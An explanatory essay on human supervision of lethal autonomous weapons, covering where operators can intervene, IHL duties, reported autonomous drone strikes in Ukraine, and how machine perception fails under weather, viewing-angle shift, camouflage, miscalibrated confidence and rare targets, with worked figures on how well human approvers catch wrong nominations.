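# Human supervision of lethal autonomous weapons and the detection of machine misperception

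## What an autonomous weapon does and where a human can supervise it

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator carrying out those steps. An engagement is one attack by the weapon on one target. Autonomous weapons include the automatic guns that navies have used against incoming missiles since the 1970s, the camera-guided drones that Russia and Ukraine are now testing against each other and, under some definitions, land mines. Much of the argument over these weapons concerns supervision, meaning who can prevent a wrong attack, when, and with what information.

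The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, defines autonomous weapons by what they do, whatever technology they use. In the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), these weapons apply force when sensor readings match a "target profile", a general description such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The person who activates the weapon therefore chooses a kind of target, and usually an area and a period, but not the particular object or the exact time and place. The weapon doesn't have to use artificial intelligence. The ICRC notes in its answers to common questions that most air-defence systems run on simple rules.

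The ICRC's definition excludes weapons that are autonomous only in other functions, such as a drone that navigates by itself or locks on to a target a person has already picked. Government experts meeting in Geneva agreed on similar wording in September 2026. Most of the confusion in news reports about Ukraine comes from ignoring this distinction.

### From sensor to strike

Engineers divide the process in different ways; six steps are enough here. Take a drone that looks for armoured vehicles with a camera.

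1. **Sensing.** The camera turns light into images. Other weapons use radar, infrared, sound or radio receivers. Anything the sensor cannot register is missing from every later step.
2. **Detection.** Software marks the parts of the image that probably contain an object and not just background.
3. **Classification.** Software assigns each object to a category, "tank" or "truck", usually with a score for how confident it is.
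4. **Tracking.** Software links detections from one image to the next, so that the tank now on the left of the picture counts as the same tank that was in the middle a second ago.
5. **Selection.** The weapon compares the tracked objects with its target profile and its other limits, and picks one to attack.
6. **Engagement.** The weapon fires or, if it is itself the munition, flies into the target, correcting its aim on the way.

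The weapon builds a representation of the scene through sensing, detection, classification and tracking. An error in that representation is a misperception, such as a missed person, a bus classified as a military truck, or a track assigned to the wrong object. But the weapon can perceive the scene correctly and still attack the wrong thing, because the people who wrote the target profile described something that is not always a lawful target. The ICRC therefore lists the design of the profile among the factors that determine a weapon's performance, along with the sensor, the software and the accuracy of the strike.

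How hard the chain is to get right depends heavily on the weapon. A ship's close-in defence gun tracks incoming objects by radar and classifies them mainly by speed and direction, since few civilian objects fly at a warship the way a missile does. The gun stays on the ship and its crew is close by, but they have little time. A missile flying at 300 metres a second arrives 50 seconds after the radar first detects it at 15 kilometres, and every step of the chain has to fit inside that time.

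A loitering munition that seeks radar emissions, such as the Israeli Harpy, circles over an area until its receiver picks up a signal of the right type, then dives at the source. Its target profile is also narrow. The ICRC counts military radars among "military objectives by nature", things that are military because of what they are, not how they are used. But the receiver detects only radar signals, so it can correctly identify an air-defence radar and fail to detect a family camped beside it.

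When a drone recognises vehicles or people by camera, it is doubtful that everything matching its target profile is a legitimate target. The ICRC contrasts a weapon set to recognise a type of enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger, with one set to strike utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, which civilians fleeing in similar trucks could easily trigger. People are even harder to classify, because a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may produce much the same sensor data as one about to shoulder it. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, a Ukrainian arms maker urges caution because soldiers on the two sides may be wearing the same uniform. His company's machine guns detect and track people automatically, but he has left out automatic firing until troops have more experience with the guns.

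### Where a person can step in

A person can act at four places on this chain. What separates them in practice is what happens if the person does nothing.

| Form of supervision | Where it falls on the chain | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Limits before launch: type of target, area, duration | Before sensing begins | The weapon is never launched |
| Engagement approval | Between selection and engagement | No attack |
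| Veto | From selection until the last moment at which the weapon can still break off | The attack goes ahead |
| Perception monitoring | During sensing, detection, classification and tracking | The weapon carries on, unless its designers made it wait |

With engagement approval, no attack proceeds until a person authorises it. With a veto, an attack proceeds unless a person stops it in time. With perception monitoring, a person checks how the weapon senses and interprets its surroundings, and restricts or stops the weapon when either looks wrong, whether or not an attack is pending.

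A 2012 Human Rights Watch report sets out the more familiar terms. A human "in the loop" must authorise the use of force, a human "on the loop" watches and can override the weapon, and with a human "out of the loop" the weapon acts without authorisation or override. The first two correspond to engagement approval and veto. Perception monitoring has no separate label, and people who do it tend to be classed as "on the loop", though they watch for perception errors rather than for engagements to veto.

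The labels describe a person's authority but not what the person knows. An operator "in the loop" may have live video of the target and its surroundings, or only an icon marked "tank". With the icon alone, the operator's approval adds very little, because they are judging the machine's conclusion without the evidence for it. The ICRC warns that people under time pressure tend to rubber-stamp the recommendations of targeting software. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* goes further than any of the labels by requiring the user to understand both the weapon and the place where it is operating, which may mean the weapon has to run at human speed.

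The pilot also has little time to intervene. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes trials in which drones had to acquire a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and then hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. At an assumed 25 metres a second, the last 500 metres take 20 seconds. A person with a veto would have those 20 seconds, less any delay on the radio link, to notice a mistake, understand it and act. The term "on the loop" covers both a crew guarding a ship and a drone pilot watching a bad picture, so it may not be a useful description of either.

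The level of human supervision can also change during a weapon's flight. Jamming can cut the link after launch, leaving a drone that took off with a human on the loop to operate unsupervised. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) argues that only what people entered before launch still counts in that situation. Grounded Curiosity holds that such earlier input cannot replace control during use. If that is right, a weapon built to keep selecting targets while jammed fails the test of human control, however carefully its users prepared.

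### What the person needs to know

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places three duties on the people who plan or carry out an attack. A commander can hand technical tasks to a machine but, in the view of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), cannot hand over the judgement of whether an attack is lawful.

The duty of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, and never civilians, civilian objects, or fighters who are surrendering, wounded or otherwise defenceless. To meet this duty, a person must know what the target is and, very often, what it is being used for at that moment. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank nearly always qualifies. A civilian lorry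 that an army has requisitioned qualifies while it is carrying soldiers to the front but not afterwards, though it looks the same. The meaning of a white flag also depends on context. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium treat it as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to negotiate.

Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. To judge this, the person supervising the weapon needs to know who and what the explosion could reach and the military value of this particular strike, and a classification score for the target helps with neither.

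The duty of precautions requires an attacker to take every feasible step to spare civilians. The attacker must verify the target, choose the means and timing that do the least harm, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. This requires a way to stop the weapon and recent information, because a street that was empty at launch may be full an hour later.

Someone using a rifle or a piloted drone can check these facts against a particular target just before shooting, but someone activating an autonomous weapon doesn't yet know what the target will be. The ICRC concludes that the user must judge every possible strike in advance, over the whole area and period of operation, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. It treats each engagement as an attack that begins at activation, and acknowledges that others define an attack differently. On its reading, the assessment is feasible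 only under tight limits. Militaries mostly keep to such limits today. They target missiles, radars and warships, usually where no civilians are present, and an operator can intervene in real time in almost every system. They are loosening these limits in the war in Ukraine.

### The record in Ukraine

Both armies use large numbers of drones with terminal guidance. A person picks the target, the drone locks on, and it flies the last stretch without help, so jamming no longer protects the target. The BBC puts that stretch at a few hundred metres, and CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports lock-on from up to 2 kilometres. Russia's Tyuvik drones also home in after an operator has chosen the target, according to their developers, as cited in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.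 Hromadske's *Ukraine successfully tested an autonomous drone interceptor for Shaheds* describes an interceptor that automates 95% of the work of bringing down an attack drone but leaves the choice of target to its operator.

Official statements can obscure the difference between a weapon that guides itself to a target and one that chooses the target. The Ukrainian ministry says that the drones in its trials struck in "fully autonomous mode", but it says in the same announcement that a human still makes the decision to strike. Six of the seven manufacturers passed the trials by hitting the vehicle in at least two of three attempts. The ministry also reports that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of 2026, but neither the trials nor this increase is evidence that machines are choosing whom to attack.

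Evidence of autonomous target selection is thin, and most of it comes from two cases. The earlier is a test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, in about mid-2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, described it to *New Scientist* in June 2026. Ten drones cut their communications, searched an area with onboard AI and attacked what they found, killing at least two Russian soldiers by his account. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* notes that there was no video feed or control link and that his company has not repeated the trial. The claim comes from one developer, and the lack of video that made the test autonomous also makes the claim nearly impossible to check. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Kyiv has not confirmed it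 and officially fields no weapon that selects and engages targets without a human.

Physical evidence supports the second case. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. The regional governor first reported two dead and nine injured, among them an eight-year-old boy, according to prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*. The toll later rose to three dead, all civilians. *The New York Times* reported on 24 August that an AI system had guided the drone that struck, with no operator involved. Meduza's summary of that article, *NYT* (2026), describes the evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six sent no radio signals. They carried small Nvidia computers. The computer in the drone that struck was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could view its stored terrain images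 and examine code that, they said, showed which kinds of target it had learned to recognise.

The absence of antennas and radio signals is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone. It is weaker evidence that the drone selected its own target, since a missile flying to fixed coordinates can also do without them. The case that it did rests on the code, and the public has only the word of Ukrainian experts and officials, who are party to the war, about what the code does. The reporters photographed the computers from two wrecked drones, but the article does not show the wreck of the drone used in the fatal attack.

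The software may have chosen only which object to hit within a site that people had selected. In the presumed method, as Meduza explains it, an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where the drone picks its final target, for instance propane tanks. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. If so, the fatal error may have been in flying rather than in recognition.

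There are signs that autonomous targeting will become more common. According to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine is running tests in Crimea of systems that select targets independently, with no reported deaths so far. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance. She also reports that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but does not say that the drones over Kyiv did so.

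Suppose a working link had connected the Zaporizhzhia drone to a conscientious supervisor under orders to spare civilians. If her task was to check the machine's interpretation of the scene, she might have found "propane tank" correct, and software trained to find tanks may have had no category for the people nearby. If her task was to approve the attack, she could have refused because of those people, but only if her screen showed them. With half a dozen drones arriving at once, she might also have had only a few seconds for each. Each task would have caught something the other could miss, but both would have taken up her limited time and attention. Should the supervisor of an autonomous weapon judge each attack, the machine's interpretation of the scene, or both?

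## How a weapon misreads what its sensors detect

The kinds of mistakes a machine makes determine whether a supervisor should judge each attack or the machine's interpretation of the scene. Some misperceptions last for only one image. Others recur whenever the weapon encounters the same fog, viewing angle or type of lorry, and the software may report them with high confidence. A person who checks the final identification can catch some of these errors, but others never appear on the screen.

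Human shooters also misidentify people, so perfect perception is the wrong standard. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, attributed about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) point out in *Filling the Empty Box* that machine-learning systems are prone to counter-intuitive mistakes that a human operator would easily notice. If people and machines make different errors, together they could catch more than either could alone, provided the person can see what the machine got wrong.

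### What fails at each stage

Errors can begin before any software runs. Dust, rain and darkness hide objects from a camera, vibration blurs the image, and a vehicle that has cooled to the temperature of the ground nearly disappears from an infrared picture. A typical classifier still divides 100% of its confidence among a fixed list of categories, whether it receives a sharp picture of a tank, a grey smear or a kind of vehicle that isn't on the list. Unless the designers added an "unknown" category or a separate check, the output for bad data looks like an ordinary identification.

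At the detection stage, the software can miss an object or report one that isn't there. Designers balance these errors by setting a threshold, the minimum confidence the software needs to report a detection. A lower threshold catches more real objects but also causes more false detections, such as of rocks and shadows. Engineers measure performance by recall, the share of real objects the software finds, and precision, the share of its reports that are correct.

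A supervisor can catch a false report more easily than a miss. A tank that isn't there shows up on the display, where the supervisor can examine and reject it, but the display gives no sign that a person next to a real tank has been missed. Changed conditions may make detectors more prone to misses. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a test in which a detector trained on one set of street images and tested on another erred mostly by missing objects.

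Weapons tend to misclassify objects that resemble targets. In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), three general-purpose AI models that can interpret images defended against simulated hostile drones, with birds and civilian drones mixed in. The models attacked at most one bird in 240 games, but each attacked civilian drones dozens of times or more, because a civilian quadcopter looks much like a hostile one. An accuracy figure averaged over birds and quadcopters would hide this difference. Crewed aircraft have also been misidentified, and CNA's cases include a US Navy jet that a Patriot air-defence battery shot down in 2003. On the ground, utility trucks that both soldiers and civilians drive pose the same problem.

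Tracking software predicts where each object will be in the next image and matches the object to a detection near that position. Suppose a tank and a bus drive behind the same building and come out a few seconds later. The software may attach the tank's track to the bus. If the weapon classified each vehicle only once, at the start, it now labels the bus a "tank". An operator who approved an attack on that track while it followed the tank has in effect approved an attack on the bus, although the original classification and the approval were both correct.

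A weapon can also get every label right and still misread the scene. "Person with rifle" accurately describes an enemy soldier, a policeman, a farmer guarding his animals and a fighter about to surrender. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, thinks autonomous weapons may work in open sky or at sea, where there is little to confuse with a target. He argues that they lack the judgement needed in a city street, and that more data and computing power won't supply it.

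That last claim is hard to prove, and people get these cases wrong too. In another of CNA's examples, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant just after a firefight. But Ramos is right that the problem isn't resolution, because a sharper camera adds little when the label is already correct. A supervisor who checks only whether the labels match the picture will miss the error.

### Errors that happen once and errors that repeat

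An isolated error comes from something particular to one moment, such as a glint of sun on a windscreen. A common-cause error comes from a condition that misleads the system whenever it is present, such as fog, an unfamiliar viewing angle or a type of vehicle missing from the training data.

Taking more images helps if a weapon's errors are random, but not if they share a cause that persists from one image to the next. Suppose a weapon misreads one image in ten at random and attacks only when three images agree. The chance of misreading three in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Now suppose the errors all come from fog, which is present one day in ten. The second and third images contain the same fog as the first, so the chance of three wrong readings is still one in ten. Using more weapons doesn't help either if they all run the same software, because they can all make the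 same mistake before anyone has understood the first one.

Tests of the largest general-purpose AI models show both kinds of error. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and all scored 100% with four tries. When they had to be right on every try and on close variants of each question, their average fell to 85.8%. These models could answer the questions but didn't do so reliably, which is the pattern of isolated errors. The rates don't apply to ordinary pictures, because the exam was built from questions that at least one model had already failed.

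*HumanSightBench* (2026) tested eight models on 2,876 visual questions that people can solve. The best model answered 65.6% correctly within three tries, which means it got about a third of the questions wrong all three times.

Models from different companies can make the same error. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a photograph of people standing around a parked aircraft. The aircraft's access panels are open, which shows that the people are crew preparing it, but models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each took them for visitors on all three attempts. Checking these models against each other would have confirmed the wrong answer. This is one picture from a benchmark designed to find such failures, and the software on a small drone is far smaller and more specialised than these models. Still, telling crew from visitors at an airfield is close to the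 judgement that the duty of distinction requires.

Agreement among sources can mislead people in the same way. In August 2009, about twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated enemy movement, and Ramos authorised his men to fire. They fired on the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. His sources may not have been independent, since everyone on the ridge expected the enemy to close in.

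### When conditions change

Machine-learning software works best on data that resemble its training data. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained and tested a system and those in which it now operates. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) lists terrain, time of day, altitude, viewpoint, lighting, sensor and weather as sources of variation in infrared drone images alone. War adds ruins, improvised armour and vehicles that nobody photographed in peacetime. Many common-cause errors come from distribution shift, because a new condition can affect every image the weapon takes.

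Bad weather alone can sharply reduce a detector's accuracy. Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), a team that includes researchers from the US Military Academy and the Defense Department, tested this in *Multiple Distribution Shift* using simulated aerial images of a city. They trained a detector on clear images to find pedestrians, vehicles, vegetation and buildings. On new clear images, its precision was 0.75 and its recall 0.62, so it missed more than a third of the objects. They then tested it on three sets of images that mixed rain, snow, fog, dust and falling leaves. On the worst set, precision fell to 0.16 and recall to 0.14, so about five in six detections were wrong and the detector missed about six in seven objects.

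Training on bad weather helped, but detectors trained on a single kind, such as snow or dust, still missed about three quarters of the objects in that worst set. Their precision on it was 0.40 to 0.46.

A detector's performance in one set of unfamiliar conditions is a poor guide to its performance in another. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) tested detectors on thermal image datasets they had not been trained on. It scored them by mean average precision, which rises towards 1 as a detector finds more objects, locates them more accurately and raises fewer false alarms. Scores averaged 0.705 on the easiest unfamiliar dataset and 0.027 on the hardest. Even a detector trained on the hardest dataset scored only 0.418 on it. Testing on the easiest dataset alone would have suggested that the detectors generalise well.

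#### Recognising the background

A weapon can misread what its sensors detect partly because its software can learn to recognize something other than the object. For more than 25 years, engineers have tested radar target recognition on a public set of images of ten types of military vehicle, and modern networks score about 99% on it. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the thin frame of ground that remained. The network identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In this collection, the ground around each type of vehicle evidently differs enough to identify it.

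Shaya then used a newer set of images showing 40 types of civilian vehicle in several kinds of terrain. A network scored 96.8% on the terrain it had trained on and 22.8% on new terrain. When Shaya removed the background from all the images, the score on new terrain rose to 30.8%, so the background had been causing some of the network's errors there, but most of the drop remained without it.

Viewing angle also affects radar recognition. Recognition depends on which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly, and *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the field, explains that even small changes of angle can change which parts those are. In Shaya's tests, networks trained at one downward angle scored 83% to 89% at that angle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% when it was 30 degrees away, and 26% when it was 45 degrees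 away.

Another of Shaya's experiments is more worrying for anyone who supervises such a system. Shaya gave the network images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle, but showed it the other 10 types only from an angle 45 degrees away. It recognised those 10 just 9% of the time, worse than when it had seen no vehicle at the test angle, and labelled nearly 90% of their images as one of the 30 familiar types. It still recognised the familiar types 69% of the time, so the system would have seemed to a user to be coping. If a weapon's library held every enemy vehicle but only some of the local civilian ones, the same effect could make it repeatedly misidentify an unfamiliar civilian lorry as a known military one.

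#### Deception

Camouflage is a shift that the enemy creates on purpose. Stein, Eker and colleagues, mostly from the Dutch defence research institute TNO, trained a detector on uncamouflaged military vehicles (*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, 2026). Its mean average precision, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones. The images were close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles were mostly still easy to see. The detector mainly struggled to tell similar types apart, since six of the seven types in the test have a turret, a barrel and tracks. Adding training images with artificial camouflage recovered a little under half of the loss.

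Confusing one tank with another has few legal consequences because both are military objectives, so this drop overstates the danger to civilians. The danger is greater when deception leads to civilian objects matching the target profile, which can happen without anyone intending it. If an army disguises its vehicles as ordinary lorries, the attacker may widen the target profile to catch them, and real lorries will then match it too.

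Unlike bad weather, an enemy trying to deceive a weapon looks for its weaknesses. Once a trick has worked against one weapon, the enemy can repeat it against all the others that run the same software. Failure rates in tests with only natural variation, such as fog, are therefore likely to be lower than in war.

All these recognition tests score single images, so none of them counts swapped tracks.

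### Confidence that doesn't fall with accuracy

A confidence score would be a useful warning if it fell whenever the software was likely to be wrong. A detector is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the detections it scores at 0.8 should be correct (*Generalization Under Scrutiny*, 2026). The figures below are invented and describe a weapon that makes 300 identifications in familiar conditions and 300 more after conditions change.

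| Stated confidence | Identifications in each condition | Right in familiar conditions | Right in changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| 70% | 100 | 71 | 45 |
| 50% | 100 | 49 | 40 |

In familiar conditions the scores are almost exactly right. In changed conditions the display shows the same scores, but a "90%" identification is now right only 60% of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each row:

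*calibration error = Σ (cases in row ÷ all cases) × |accuracy in row − confidence in row|*

The gaps average 0.7 points in the familiar conditions (0, 1 and 1) and about 22 points in the changed conditions (30, 25 and 10).

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental target-recognition program that had done well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data (Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, carried by Air & Space Forces Magazine, December 2021).

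These are round numbers from an official's remarks, not supported by a count of images. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the case doesn't show which change caused the problem. The angle is a plausible cause, because accuracy fell steeply with angle in Shaya's radar tests.

The program itself is five years old, but newer software has the same weakness. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models that sort satellite and aerial images by the kind of place they show. On clean images, the models averaged 84% accuracy, with a calibration error of about 4 points. Simulated cloud cut accuracy to 34% at medium severity and 15% at the highest severity, when it covered the whole image. At the highest severity, calibration error ranged from 32 to 82 points across models, and nearly all the models were overconfident. A person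 couldn't tell much from an image full of cloud either, but would know that. A rule that passed only low-confidence cases to a human would have let most of these errors through.

Lehmann and colleagues tried to correct the scores in advance, by rescaling them all by a factor chosen on clean images and by averaging several classifiers, but neither method could counteract the loss of calibration. Another method roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. The models that were best calibrated on clean images were often not the best under cloud, so a buyer couldn't have used a standard test to pick the right one. A separate approach uses software that checks for signs of unreliability other than the model's own confidence.

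Better calibration wouldn't make the weapon accurate. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* cites a test on foggy street scenes in which recalibration improved the confidence scores, but the detector still placed objects less accurately in the fog. As an extreme example, suppose 2% of the vehicles on a road are lawful targets. A program that gave every vehicle a 2% chance of being a target would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them.

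### When lawful targets are rare

The share of a weapon's identifications that are wrong depends on how common targets are in its surroundings, as well as on its software. A hypothetical weapon scans 1,000 vehicles on a road, of which 20 are lawful targets. It flags 95% of the targets (19 vehicles) and 2% of the 980 vehicles it must not attack (about 20), so roughly half of its identifications are wrong. Its maker could still truthfully say that it classifies about 98% of all vehicles correctly.

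The general rule is a form of Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the share of vehicles that are lawful targets, *r* the share of targets that the weapon recognises and *f* the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flags, then

*share of flags that are right = p × r ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)*

Because *p* is small on an ordinary road, false flags come from a much larger group than correct ones, so even a low false-flag rate produces many of them. The table applies the rule to three situations.

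| Situation | Lawful targets per 1,000 vehicles | Wrongly flagged share of the rest | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road, familiar conditions | 20 | 2% | 19 | about 20 | 49% |
| Road, changed conditions | 20 | 10% | 19 | 98 | 16% |
| Area where half the vehicles are military targets | 500 | 2% | 475 | 10 | 98% |

In the third row, the same software is right 98% of the time. If its makers had tested it only there, they would have had good reason to assign high confidence to its flags. If the weapon were then moved to the road, it would show similar scores but be wrong half the time, even with a working camera and good weather. A change in the mix of vehicles is also a distribution shift, and it is hard to notice because each image looks normal.

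The second row is the worrying case, because changed conditions raise the false-flag rate from 2% to 10% and the number of wrong flags from about 20 to 98. In this row the weapon is still assumed to recognise 95% of the real targets, which is generous given how recall fell in the bad weather that Ngu and colleagues studied. If it recognised only 60% of them, it would flag 12 targets along with the 98 other vehicles, and 11% of its flags would be right.

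The totals also don't show how the errors are distributed. The 98 wrong flags could be spread across many types of vehicle, or they could include every refrigerated lorry on the road. A reviewer who saw all the flagged vehicles side by side might spot the lorries quickly, but might not if the vehicles appeared one at a time, each with a label and a high score. To approve only the lawful attacks, the reviewer would have to reject about five of every six flagged vehicles.

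## Approving each attack before it happens

Engagement approval looks like the strictest form of supervision because the weapon can't attack until a person approves. How many wrongful attacks it prevents depends on how many of the machine's wrong nominations that person rejects. An operator who approves every nomination delays wrongful attacks but doesn't prevent them.

Roff and Moyes (2016) start from two premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" at a computer's prompt, without understanding the situation, isn't exercising control in any substantive sense.

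### One approval, step by step

Suppose a drone is watching the road with 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them lawful targets. Its software flags a lorry as a military truck and sends the nomination to an operator some kilometres away. A minimal nomination contains only a label, a position and a confidence score. A fuller one also includes the image that the software classified, live video, a wider view of the surroundings and a record of what the lorry has done over the past few minutes. Only the fuller version can show the operator a family in the back of the lorry or a clinic next to it.

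The operator needs something to check the nomination against. The confidence score can't serve this purpose because it comes from the same software that may have made the mistake. A second look at the same image is better, since people notice some errors that software makes, but fog or a bad angle can mislead both. Stronger checks use information the software didn't have, such as a camera on another aircraft, a map of hospitals and friendly units, or a radio call to troops who can see the road. Sometimes the best check is to wait, for example to see who gets out of a vehicle.

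These checks take time. In familiar conditions, the weapon in the example flags about 39 vehicles, 19 of them correctly. An operator needs 13 minutes to check them all at 20 seconds each, or about two hours at three minutes each. In changed conditions, when each nomination most needs a careful look, the weapon flags about 117 vehicles, and three-minute checks would take nearly six hours.

The operator judges one lorry at one moment, but the weapon acts later, on a track, a description or a set of coordinates. A drone flying at an assumed 25 metres a second needs 80 seconds to cover 2 kilometres. In that time, a lorry doing 50 kilometres an hour travels about 1.1 kilometres and may end up beside a bus queue, or the software may have moved the track to another vehicle. The duty of precautions still applies after the approval, so the operator has to keep watching or attach conditions, for example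 that the weapon may hit only this lorry, on this stretch of road, within the next minute, and must otherwise request approval again. If she instead approves attacks on "the military trucks on this road", she is setting limits in advance, and nobody is judging the individual attacks.

### Sharkey's five levels

The best-known argument against relying on approval comes from Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics critical of autonomous weapons. His *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) adapts a scale from research on how people supervise machines.

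| Level | What the program does | What the person does | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not select targets | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Lists possible targets | Chooses which to attack | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve before the attack | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Selects a target and attacks unless stopped | Has a limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
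| 5 | Selects a target and attacks | Has no part in it | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects engagement approval (Level 3), which many people regard as the safe arrangement. His reason is psychological. He distinguishes the quick, automatic reasoning people use to ride a bicycle from the slow, deliberate reasoning they need for a diplomatic decision. Deliberate reasoning takes attention and memory, and stress or hurry easily disrupts it. Automatic reasoning comes first, and overriding it takes effort.

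Sharkey lists four habits of automatic reasoning that are dangerous in someone approving attacks. People reasoning this way ignore ambiguity, so they treat an object that might be a target as if it were one. They invent causes and intentions, so an observer who sees people loading muckrakes on to a truck may conclude that they are loading rifles. They are biased towards belief, so they more readily accept a target that a computer suggests. They also consider only the evidence in view, without asking what is missing, so they may assume a man firing a rifle is hostile because they haven't noticed the wolf that is after his goats.

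The fourth habit matters most for misperception. An operator who reasons quickly from a picture of a lorry with a box around it will probably not wonder whether the software missed any people.

The line between levels 2 and 3 is less firm than the table suggests. Sharkey warns that people tend to accept the first item on a ranked list, which makes choosing from the list much like approving a single nomination. And an operator at level 3 with live video and ten minutes could deliberate more than one at level 2 with five targets and thirty seconds. But it does matter that operators at level 3 always see the machine's decision before forming their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper on the supervision of AI systems generally, cites evidence that people are more likely to agree with a machine's decision if they see it first.

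### Counting the errors that an approver catches

Psychologists have a standard way to measure how well a person tells two kinds of thing apart, and it fits this job. Treat the approver as a detector of wrong nominations. A hit is a wrong nomination that she rejects, and a false alarm is a right nomination that she rejects. Her sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

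The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 0.84 for 80% and about −1.64 for 5%. If d′ is zero, the approver rejects right and wrong nominations equally often. The higher d′ is, the better she separates them.

In familiar conditions, an approver who rejects 80% of the roughly 20 wrong nominations and 5% of the 19 right ones has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5, and about 4 wrongful attacks go ahead. If she rejects only 30% of the wrong ones, her d′ falls to about 1.1 and about 14 go ahead. The table adds two other approvers.

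| Approver | Wrong nominations rejected | Right nominations rejected | d′ | Wrongful attacks | Lawful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | – | about 20 | 19 |
| Rejects one in twenty at random | 5% | 5% | 0 | about 19 | 18 |
| Deferential | 30% | 5% | 1.1 | about 14 | 18 |
| Attentive | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | about 4 | 18 |
| Attentive and more cautious | 95% | 20% | 2.5 | about 1 | 15 |

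The last two approvers have the same d′, so they are equally good at telling lorries from military trucks, but the cautious one demands more evidence before she says yes. She therefore blocks three more wrongful attacks than the other approver, and three more lawful ones. Commanders can change how much evidence an approver demands with an instruction such as "if in doubt, refuse". Such an instruction doesn't raise her d′, which takes better evidence, more time or more skill.

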